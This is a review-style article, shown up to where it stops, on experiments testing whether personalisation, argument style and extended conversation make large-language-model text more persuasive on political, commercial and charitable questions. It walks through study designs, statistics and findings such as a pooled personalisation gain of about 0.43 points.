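# How personalisation, argument style and long conversations affect the persuasive power of AI

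## The three proposed mechanisms and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of text from large language models to change what people believe, how they judge an issue or what they do. These models learn from very large bodies of writing to predict how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Since about 2022, researchers have tested how well such text persuades people, mostly on political questions but also on health, shopping, charity and conspiracy theories. They are particularly interested in three properties of chatbots: they can fit an argument to the individual, they argue in a recognisable style, and they can continue a conversation for as long as the person likes.

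In a typical experiment, a participant in a paid online survey reads a policy statement, such as that the government should raise fuel duty, and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. She then exchanges messages for about ten minutes with a chatbot that the researchers have told to argue for the policy, and rates her agreement again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this format in three studies with a total of 76,977 British adults. Participants answered three questions on an issue, explained their view in their own words, and had a conversation of two to ten turns with the chatbot, where a turn is one message from the participant and the chatbot's reply. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

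A person's answers can change without persuasion. People waver when asked the same question twice, and those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which answers the same questions without being exposed to the persuasive messages. Suppose the average rises from 48 to 57 in the chatbot group and from 48 to 50 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the 7-point gap between the groups at the end, and the other 2 points would have appeared anyway. Even with a good control group, the result may overstate persuasion, because participants who have just read ten minutes of argument for fuel duty can usually guess what the researchers hope to see and may answer accordingly.

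### Why anyone expected these mechanisms to work

Tailoring is any adaptation of a message to the person who receives it. In most AI research, personalisation means tailoring based on information about the person supplied to the chatbot, such as their age, party or stated opinion. The case for it long predates AI. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) quotes a textbook whose chief lesson is that a good persuader adapts the message to the receiver. It also notes that political campaigns widely practise microtargeting, which is personalisation based on several attributes of a voter. Scholars were less sure than campaigners that personalisation works. It was also laborious to test, because a researcher had to identify the relevant traits and write or select a message for each kind of person. A language model can write a new message for every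 reader in seconds. It can also ask questions and use the answers, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*.

One proposed mechanism is argument style. Jones and Bergen suggest that models could pick up argumentative forms, rhetoric and emotional language from their training text, which contains a great deal of writing meant to persuade. Models have also learned more facts and points of view than any one person could, including little-known facts and obscure variants of a belief. Some researchers test style by instructing a chatbot to follow a named strategy, such as moral reframing (arguing from values the listener already holds). Others count certain kinds of words in its output, such as words about right and wrong or words that signal how certain a claim is.

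In a long conversation, the chatbot can answer the objections a person states, whereas the writer of a static message, which the person reads once and cannot answer, has to guess them. Having to reply also makes the person think about the subject. Jones and Bergen suggest that over weeks or months, people who treat chatbots as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners might come to trust them and defer to them.

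Conversation could also hinder persuasion. People who encounter information that contradicts a firmly held view often counterargue, raising objections aloud or silently, and a conversation gives them more opportunity to do so. Argyle and colleagues therefore included motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. Before collecting any data, they predicted that a generic static message would persuade least, a microtargeted static message somewhat more, a six-turn argument more still, and a six-turn motivational interview most.

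### Two routes to a changed opinion

Much of this reasoning relies on the elaboration likelihood model, a social psychology theory that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo began developing in the late 1970s. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) begins with a problem in the field. Decades of experiments had shown that almost any feature of a message could increase persuasion, reduce it or make no difference. Even attributing a message to an expert, which should help, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made the message less persuasive.

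Petty and Cacioppo's explanation is based on elaboration, the extent to which a person carefully considers information relevant to the issue. This ranges along a continuum from no thought at all to scrutiny of every argument. In their example, a finance minister proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults a tax lawyer, reworks her own taxes under the new rules and lists the points for and against. Another supports the reform because the minister seems trustworthy. The first citizen has taken what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, where persuasion depends on the merits of the arguments. The second has taken the peripheral route, where it depends on a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive speaker or the sheer number of arguments.

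Which route a person takes depends on her motivation and ability to think about the message. Motivation depends on things like whether the issue affects her and whether she enjoys thinking. Ability depends on distraction, prior knowledge and how easy the message is to understand. As either falls, cues matter more and arguments less. According to the theory, attitude change that comes mostly from weighing arguments should last longer, resist opposing messages better and predict behaviour better than change that comes mostly from cues.

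The same feature of a message can thus affect readers differently, depending on how hard they are thinking. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, use the number of arguments as an example. Readers who are not thinking hard may simply count the arguments, so that adding even weak ones makes a message more persuasive. Readers who are thinking hard judge each argument, so weak ones make the message less persuasive. Experimenters use this difference to find out which route people took. They give some participants strong arguments and others weak ones, and if the quality of the arguments makes no difference to final attitudes, the participants were not reading closely. As the theory predicts, distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive, because it interrupts favourable thoughts, and weak arguments more persuasive, because it interrupts objections.

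A chatbot's reply full of facts might persuade because the reader weighs the facts or because there are so many of them, and a rating taken one minute later looks the same in both cases. Follow-up surveys help somewhat, since the theory links careful thought to lasting change, but lasting change is only indirect evidence of careful thought. Unless the experimenter has separately measured or manipulated how hard people think, the theory can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, because it lets a feature help, hurt or do nothing depending on that effort.

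### Matching a message to a person

Psychologists call it message matching when a message is fitted to some characteristic of its recipient, such as personality, identity or values. Petty and Briñol report that matching usually increases persuasion, and they explain this by the same processes. When readers give the message little thought, the match can work as a cue (this sounds like me, so I agree). When they are already thinking hard, it can make their thoughts more favourable. Personal relevance can also lead people to examine the evidence more carefully, which makes strong evidence more persuasive and weak evidence less so. On this account, tailoring a weak argument can make it less persuasive. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) also describes cases in which matching failed or backfired.

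The measured benefit of matching a message to its audience depends on what the matched message is compared with. If a message matched to people's values moves them 4 points further than one matched to the opposite values, it may have gained 4 points over a neutral message, or it may have gained nothing while the mismatched message lost 4 points by putting readers off. Studies commonly confuse these two possibilities, according to *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance*, which reports experiments in which mismatching reduced persuasion. Including a good generic message lets researchers tell the two apart. It is also the more practical comparison, because a campaigner without personal data would send a generic message and would be unlikely to choose a mismatched one.

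The standard classification of tailoring comes from health communication. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the goal of preparing people to process a message, for instance by getting their attention, from the goal of acting on whatever determines the behaviour in question. It lists three strategies for reaching these goals: signalling that the message is meant for a particular person, giving people feedback about themselves, and content matching, which directs the message at the specific beliefs, expectations or skills that affect whether that person achieves the desired result. The paper uses "personalization" only for the signalling strategy, a much narrower sense than the one current in AI research.

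A digest of that work by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health* (2010), illustrates the strategies in a single message about exercise. Phrases such as "based on the information you provided" and a mention of the reader's two young children signal that the message is for her. Telling her that she gets less exercise than the Surgeon General recommends is feedback. Listing ways around her two obstacles, lack of time and fear of injury, is content matching. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* similarly distinguishes telling people that information is relevant to them from giving them relevant information. A program that presents the case for eating fruit only to people who eat none does the latter, even if it never mentions that it chose the message for them.

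The distinction matters for chatbots because much of what researchers call personalisation may be signalling. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) observe that many experiments that tailor messages to demographic traits can be read as contextualisation, a form of signalling in which the writer sets the message in a context familiar to the recipient. In their own experiment, the contextualising chatbot said it would explain the matter in terms of the participant's background, then drew analogies from her work, studies or hobbies while making the same points that everyone else received. This might win her attention, but it doesn't address the reasons for her opinion. Suppose she opposes higher fuel duty because her mother lives miles from the nearest bus stop, and she believes people like her mother would have no alternative to driving. Only an argument about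 rural transport addresses that belief. Her age and party wouldn't reveal it to the chatbot, but she might well mention it in conversation, and even a chatbot that was given no data about her could then tailor its reply. When researchers compare a "personalised" conversation with an ordinary one, they are therefore testing what the supplied data add to the tailoring that conversation already permits.

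### What counts as persuasion

Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, distinguish three things a persuader might try to change. A belief is a judgement of probability, such as thinking that fuel duty would cut traffic. An attitude is an evaluation, such as favouring the duty, and a behaviour is an overt action, such as signing a petition for it. Changing one of these does not necessarily change the others.

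Most AI experiments measure opinion shift, the movement on an agreement scale described above. This measure is useful because it concerns the participant's own view and has an obvious unit. Some researchers instead report the odds that a person agrees more after the persuasion than before. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. If 40 in 100 people in one condition end up agreeing more, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 50 in 100 do so in another condition, the odds are 1, which is 50 per cent higher. In this example, a 50 per cent rise in the odds means ten more people in every hundred, but starting from 10 in 100, the same rise would mean only about four more. Odds do not measure how far anyone moved, so odds and points on a scale cannot be converted into each other without further information.

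Perceived persuasiveness is easier to measure. Researchers show people a message and ask how convincing it is, or which of two messages convinces them more. In their survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) class such ratings as a proxy, because a reader can rate a message as very persuasive without changing her opinion. She may think the argument is well made but still reject it. Or she may have agreed from the start, in which case she will probably rate the message highly and has little room left to move. Petty and Briñol note that people are generally biased in favour of messages on their own side, so ratings partly reflect prior agreement. A tailored message could get higher ratings merely because it sounds congenial.

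Behaviour is the hardest outcome to measure and usually the one that persuaders care about. Many researchers measure intentions instead, asking whether someone would vote, buy or donate, though Noels and colleagues warn that hypothetical intentions can predict real actions poorly. Argyle and colleagues cite earlier work on microtargeting whose conclusions differed depending on whether the outcome was support for a candidate, support for a party, intention to vote or actual votes. In advice settings, Yazan and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which is a shift in attitude, from reliance, which is following the chatbot's advice in a decision. Someone with no prior opinion on a subject can still rely on advice about it.

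The studies also differ in design. A randomised experiment that changes one feature of the persuader can show that the feature caused a difference in persuasion, at least for the people and issues studied. An analysis of a chatbot's wording can show which words accompany persuasion, but cannot by itself show that they cause it. Follow-up surveys show how much of an effect lasts, and studies outside paid surveys show whether people will engage with a persuasive chatbot without being paid.

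### How many people an experiment needs

Whether chatbots persuade at all is a much easier question than whether personalisation makes them more persuasive. The added effect may be small, and small differences demand very large samples. The arithmetic is short. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average, and let δ be the true difference between two groups of n people each. By chance alone, the difference that the researchers observe will scatter around δ with a standard error of σ√(2/n). Under the usual convention they accept a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that pure chance would pass 5 per cent of the time, counting both directions. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing it, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) and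 solving for n gives

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

If σ is 20 points on the 100-point scale, an illustrative value, detecting a difference of 2 points requires 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 4, or about 1,570 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points, roughly the size at issue for personalisation, requires about 33,900 people per group. A difference a little over a fifth as large needs a sample more than twenty times as large because the formula divides by δ².

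Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for the answers participants gave beforehand. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64 per cent of the variance, and the two requirements fall to about 560 and 12,200 people per group. Hackenburg and colleagues make this adjustment. Detecting the smaller difference still takes an unusually large experiment. Argyle and colleagues had about 1,800 people in each of two studies, spread over six conditions, and describe their design as well able to detect differences of 2 points or more. By the formula, some 300 people per condition are enough for that only if the spread left after adjustment is no more than about 9 points, or if the researchers pool several conditions. Either way, the studies were too small to detect differences of half a point.

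An experiment with 150 people per group and no adjustment has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so an observed difference must exceed 4.5 points to be statistically significant. If personalisation truly adds 0.43 points, the experiment will most likely find no significant difference, which researchers may misread as evidence that personalisation does not work. If it finds a significant benefit by chance, the estimate will be at least ten times too large. Small studies can therefore rule out a very large benefit from personalisation, but they cannot determine whether there is a small one.

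## Experiments comparing tailored and generic written messages

Researchers were testing matched messages long before language models could write them. A 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled the results of 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) treats the benefit of matching as well established, but cites that meta-analysis for the view that part of the apparent benefit comes from the studies' methods.

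Research on political campaigns gave less reason to expect tailoring to work. Microtargeting can only help if different people respond best to different messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reviews earlier work, including a set of 59 experiments on political advertising, in which political messages swayed people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits.

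*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the most careful test of tailored messages before language models. According to MIT News, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 people video adverts about a US citizenship bill or universal basic income, then used the results to train a statistical model to predict which advert would work best on whom. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advert predicted to work best on them, the advert that had done best overall, or one picked at random, while a control group got only basic information about the policy. Choosing the advert by a single attribute, such as party, was 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best overall advert. Using up to four attributes added nothing. The benefit varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller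 in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

A gain of 70 per cent can still be small in points. If the best overall advert moved people 3 points, the targeted one would move them about 5. Tappin and colleagues also had data on how thousands of people had reacted to each advert, whereas a language model writing a message for a 61-year-old religious conservative has only a description of him to work from.

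### Ratings of personality-matched messages

Matz and colleagues used short prompts to tailor adverts to personality traits. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to "write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and changed the adjectives to "reserved and quiet" for introverts. Participants compared the two adverts on an 11-point scale and then took a personality test. Among 471 people, those who scored higher on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness tended to prefer the advert written for that trait. The study found no such tendency for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the adverts, or that it had tailored them to particular personalities, made no detectable difference.

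They found a similar pattern for politics. In another sample, 192 people divided 100 points among five speeches for climate action, each built on a different moral value. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but people who cared more about purity or about preventing harm did not.

Such results show which of several messages a person prefers, but not whether any of them changed her mind or beat an ordinary advert. Matz and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by asking what people would pay. In one study, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extravert advert, after adjustment for what they would pay for it in the other adverts. In a stricter design, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advert. They still rated the advert higher if it matched their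 personality, but the difference in what they would pay was no longer significant.

Only the last study included a generic message. ChatGPT wrote adverts for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, each tailored to the most pronounced personality trait of one of 297 participants. On first viewing, people rated the personalised Rome advert 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a 7-point scale, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip, on a slider that went up to $2,000. For the trainers, neither difference was significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip leaves more room for meaningful personalisation than a pair of shoes because it offers many possible activities.

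The Rome result may also be partly due to a weaker generic advert. In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, the generic advert has about 70 words, while the three personalised ones have between 90 and 120 and give more detail about what to do in the city. If the other adverts followed this pattern, part of the gain came from longer, more detailed text, which would have appealed to anyone.

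Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, applied the idea to political adverts in four studies, two of which showed that personalised adverts can be generated and checked automatically. They matched the adverts to openness to experience, a trait that a language model can infer fairly well from the texts a person reads. According to a follow-up paper, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, participants rated the personalised adverts as more persuasive than non-personalised ones, which is again a different measure from a change of opinion. The follow-up experiments compared matched adverts with mismatched ones.

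### Opinions after a tailored political message

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead. They collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, education, religion, occupation, party and ideology, and had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words, each arguing for one of four policy positions. Most participants got a message tailored to one to nine of their own attributes. Others got one tailored to attributes they did not have, or a generic one written without personal data. A control group read nothing. They told GPT-4 to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the reader, without mentioning the reader's details. Participants then answered five questions about the policy. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

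| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the right attributes | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All four | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. A large benefit from this kind of tailoring is therefore implausible, but a benefit of half a point remains possible. Each additional attribute used in the tailoring changed the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and no single attribute worked better than the others.

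Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments for a policy may depend little on who reads them. GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what particular groups think. Or it may have known the typical view of, say, Democrats, and written for that stereotype, which would put off the many Democrats who don't fit it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Some evidence suggests that the tailoring was faint. People who read a correctly tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say their message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

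Argyle and colleagues reached much the same result a year later with a different design. In May 2024 they ran one study on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and one on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom, with 1,819. Participants answered three policy questions before and after the treatment, and GPT-4 always argued against the position a person had started with. (People who started out neutral could get either side, except that a programming error gave all of those in the immigration study the pro-immigration side.) There were four persuasive treatments:

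- a single generic message;
- a single microtargeted message, for which GPT-4 had the person's demographic details, party and ideology;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which GPT-4 asked questions and was not to introduce any new arguments.

Two control groups read a message about board games or chatted about them. Since their answers did not differ, Argyle and colleagues combined them.

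The treatments moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points relative to the controls, except for the motivational interview on immigration, which had no significant effect. The generic message, the microtargeted message and the direct argument had effects of similar size. The interview, which Argyle and colleagues had expected to persuade most, was often the weakest. The results were similar for people's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. When participants were grouped by initial opinion, no approach clearly beat the others in any group, though the studies may again have been too small to detect a small benefit.

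Moderating people's opinions mostly did not make them more respectful of their opponents. Only the two conversations about education increased respect, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in them.

GPT-4 had the participant's background information in both interactive treatments as well as for the microtargeted message, which limits what the studies can show about conversation. Comparing the microtargeted message with the direct argument, an interactive treatment, isolates the effect of interaction fairly well, but the generic message differs from the direct argument in both interaction and personalisation. The studies also included no conversation in which GPT-4 lacked the background information, so they could not measure what that information added to a conversation. Later experiments on live debate examined this question.

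Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument of each GPT-4 text in one sentence, and compared the summaries by meaning. The full texts differed between treatments, but the main arguments overlapped heavily. Argyle and colleagues take this as a sign of a clean experiment, because no treatment had the advantage of better arguments. The overlap may also explain why microtargeting added so little. If GPT-4 made the same case to everyone and used the personal details mainly to adjust the wording, it did little to match the content to the reader. However, one-sentence summaries could miss finer differences, such as the choice of examples.

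### What a mismatched message costs

Hackenburg and Margetts tested generic messages as well as correctly and wrongly tailored ones, so their results separate the effect of correct tailoring from the penalty for wrong tailoring. On NATO support, GPT-4's correctly tailored messages were 2.75 points less persuasive than its generic ones, a reduction of a third, and its wrongly tailored messages were 7.41 points less persuasive. A researcher who tested only the two tailored conditions would have found a 4.66-point advantage for correct tailoring and reported it as a gain from tailoring.

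Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, found the same thing on a smaller scale. They had GPT-4 write in the language of Democrats or of Republicans, without naming a party, and showed the messages to 4,955 Americans. Across all the issues, messages in the style of the reader's own party had no significant advantage over messages in the other party's style or over messages with no partisan style. On vaccine mandates, which the messages argued against, the matching style moved opinion 3.69 points further than the opposing style, but messages with no partisan style did just as well as the matching ones. On the claim that US elections are rigged, the matching style had an advantage of 4.26 points over the opposing style and 2.55 points over no partisan style, though the smaller difference was not significant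 after correction for the number of tests.

Most of the personality studies did not test a generic message, so they cannot show how much of the effect comes from matched messages persuading more and how much from mismatched messages persuading less. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite their Rome advert as partial evidence that matching helps.

The two effects also differed in experiments on giving to charity. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short social media posts, each appealing for a different cancer charity, and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People or OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the posts. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone who differed from the reader on all four. For example, an older, religious,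 right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. The first study had 658 participants and the second had 642.

Readers rated AI posts as less persuasive when they were wrongly tailored, but correct tailoring gave the posts no advantage over generic ones. In the second study, generic posts scored 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, correctly tailored ones 4.93 and wrongly tailored ones 4.55. The first study had a similar result, and in both studies the wrongly tailored AI posts also got fewer likes. Human posts did not clearly do worse when aimed at the wrong reader, possibly because their writers had tailored them less strongly.

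The donations look different. In the first study, correct tailoring raised no more money than generic posts, and the shortfall for wrongly tailored posts relative to generic ones was not significant for either kind of author taken separately. In the second, correctly tailored posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, generic ones 11.1 per cent and wrongly tailored ones 11.0 per cent, so here there was a gain from tailoring and practically no penalty. (The AI posts raised more than the human ones in both studies, 13.3 against 10.5 per cent in the second.)

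Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better the second time because the human writers were now addressing people like themselves. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI posts were the same ones as in the first study, and the gain was not reliably different for human and AI posts. It seems at least as likely that the effect is small and reached significance in one study but not the other. The gain over generic posts was also tiny, at about a quarter of a cent per post, and the researchers had supplied the money.

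In practice nobody sets out to send mismatched messages, but a campaign with inaccurate data will send some by mistake. If a fraction e of recipients get a message meant for someone else, the average effect is (1 − e) × matched + e × mismatched. This beats sending everyone the generic message only if

e < (matched − generic) / (matched − mismatched)

If a correctly tailored message gains 1 point over a generic one and a wrongly tailored message loses 3, tailoring works better on average as long as fewer than one recipient in four gets the wrong version. If the gain is half a point and the loss is still 3, the limit is one in seven. Caffier and colleagues similarly advise charities to use generic appeals if the data are unreliable.

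### Did the experiments use the wrong traits?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, replied to Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter whose title frames the question as "when", not "if", AI can make personalised persuasion work better. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), the letter objected that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that the study had used "simple sociodemographics" rather than "rich psychological characteristics", so a null result was to be expected. The second objection assumes that tailoring works when it engages something the person cares about, and that age or education is at best a rough guide to that. Teeny still held this view in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), where he gave the example of an advertiser who shows a science-fiction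 fan a commercial for a fantasy film, not knowing that she can't stand dragons and elves.

Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first objection, agreeing that their experiment does not show that AI personalisation can never work. They reject the second because party, race, age and gender are among the strongest known influences on political attitudes, so it would be odd if they were useless for choosing a political argument. Campaigns also have these data, but rarely know how open to experience a voter is. Hackenburg and Margetts add that they measured changes in opinion in a large randomised experiment, which several of the studies on the other side did not.

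Both sides have a point, but the evidence for Teeny and Matz's position is weaker than it appears. The studies that tailored messages to psychological traits also differ from the political experiments in other ways. Most tested messages promoting products, they measured ratings or stated willingness to pay, and few included a generic message. Any of these differences could explain why they found a benefit. Results within the personality studies also varied in ways that nobody predicted. Tailoring to openness and extraversion worked fairly consistently, but tailoring to agreeableness never did. Matz and colleagues explained this only afterwards, suggesting for instance that agreeable people are easily persuaded by any message.

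A fair test would compare both kinds of trait in one experiment, with the same issues, the same model and opinion as the outcome. Some participants would read a generic message that the model had tried to make as persuasive as possible, others one tailored to their demographics, and others one tailored to their values or personality. A further group would read messages tailored to other participants, which would separate the effect of a good fit from the other effects of tailoring a text. The researchers would also have to ask participants beforehand how much each trait matters to them, and predict that tailoring to a trait improves on the generic message more when the trait matters more to the person. Without that step the theory is hard to refute, because researchers can explain any failure of tailoring by saying that the person didn't care about the trait.

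Such an experiment would need more than 11,000 people to detect a 1-point advantage, with about 2,260 in each of the four groups and the control. This estimate uses the sample-size formula given earlier, with the same assumptions about the spread of answers and the same adjustment for initial opinions. The experiment should also use a current model, since the newest one in any of these experiments, GPT-4.5, dates from early 2025 and later models may be better at working out what a particular reader cares about.

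## Experiments that give a chatbot information about the person

Testing whether personal data make a chatbot more persuasive requires running the same chatbot with and without them. Argyle and colleagues did not do this, but several other teams have, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one experiment, GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than human opponents. In another, more than eighty times as large, personal data made hardly any difference.

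### GPT-4 in live debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates. They varied whether the opponent was GPT-4 or another participant, whether the opponent had information about the person, and whether people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions on the topic. They ran 50 debates for each of the twelve combinations. The information was the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

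Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. They then learned which side they had to argue, which the researchers had chosen at random. Each side wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and GPT-4 had to keep each to one or two sentences. Afterwards participants rated their agreement again. The researchers reversed the ratings of those who had argued in favour (a rating of A became 6 − A), so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent.

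The results compare each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data. The odds are the odds that a participant's final rating was above any given point on the scale, adjusted for their first rating.

| Opponent | Change in odds of agreeing more | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
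| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Salvi and colleagues also reported the first result as a percentage. When GPT-4 with personal data and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. The human was more persuasive in the other 35.6 per cent of cases, and 64.4 divided by 35.6 is 1.81, which is 81 per cent above even odds.

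The 81.2 per cent is not the effect of personalisation, although it is easy to quote it that way. It combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. The comparison that isolates the data is between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them. For this the paper gives a p-value of 0.04 but no effect size. The table implies one, however: 1.812 divided by 1.219 is 1.49, so the data raised the odds by about 49 per cent. In the other units, GPT-4 with data would be the more persuasive about 60 per cent of the time. Working back from the p-value, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 per cent to about 117 per cent. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the data helped and very poor evidence of how much. (The slightly different figure of 81.7 per cent comes from an earlier version with 820 participants, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro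 and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, and has the same human comparison group.)

The study also had no control group that skipped the debate, so it cannot give a persuasive effect in the usual sense. Arguing for an assigned side seems to have influenced people by itself, since participants in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data tended to move towards that side. In a simpler analysis, those who faced GPT-4 with personal data ended 0.36 points closer to their opponent's position than those who faced a human, on a scale with a range of 4. Part of that gap exists because people who debated a human tended to move away from their opponent's position.

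Salvi and colleagues sorted the 30 topics by strength of opinion. They had 60 other Americans rate a pool of propositions and measured how far the average rater was from neutral. Keeping the penny in circulation was a weak-opinion topic, using animals in research a moderate one, and considering race in college admissions a strong one. GPT-4 with data about the person was clearly more persuasive than human opponents on the weak and moderate topics. On the strong topics, its estimated odds of persuading were still 64.2 per cent higher, but the interval ran from −14.7 to +216.1 per cent.

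This result is too imprecise to show that personalisation works on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones, although Yazan and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim. The estimate of 64 per cent is not much below the overall figure, and each group of topics had only 50 debates per condition. GPT-4 with personal data also had a significant advantage in all three groups of topics in the study's preregistered analysis, which left out the humans with personal data. All of these figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so they do not show whether the benefit of the data depends on strength of opinion.

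It is unclear how GPT-4 used the six facts. It used much more logical and analytical language than the humans did, but its writing looked the same on every measure with or without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data affected which arguments it chose. The human opponents may have gained nothing from the same facts because they had to read and use them under time pressure. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 realised that it was an AI, and those who believed this conceded more, perhaps because losing to a machine is less embarrassing. Adjusting for this belief reduced the advantage of GPT-4 with data, but only to 70.2 per cent.

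### Three ways of using personal data

The study of 76,977 British adults by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, can measure much smaller differences. It covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and the researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had information about the participant. They tried three methods:

- They added the participant's initial rating and her written explanation of it to the chatbot's instructions.
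- They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on selected examples, in this case about 9,000 highly persuasive earlier conversations. In about half of these, the model also saw the participant's rating, explanation and nine further facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in her opinion and how important she found the issue.
- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, on 56,283 conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. In the personalised version, the reward model had all the personal information when it scored the drafts.

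The supplement to Hackenburg and colleagues' paper breaks the benefit down into eleven estimates. In the table, "open models" are freely available models, such as Llama, that the researchers trained for general conversation. "Developers' models", such as GPT-4o, kept the training their companies gave them.

| Study | Models | Extra training for persuasion | Gain from personal data (points) | 95% confidence interval |
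|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | None | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first conversation | Developers' | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | Developers' | None | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Open | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Open | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Open | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
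| 2 | Developers' | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developers' | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developers' | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developers' | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

To pool the estimates, the researchers gave more weight to the precise ones. If xᵢ is an estimate and sᵢ its standard error, the pooled gain is

Σ(xᵢ/sᵢ²) / Σ(1/sᵢ²)

which comes to 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single estimate exceeds 1 point, though several of the intervals do.

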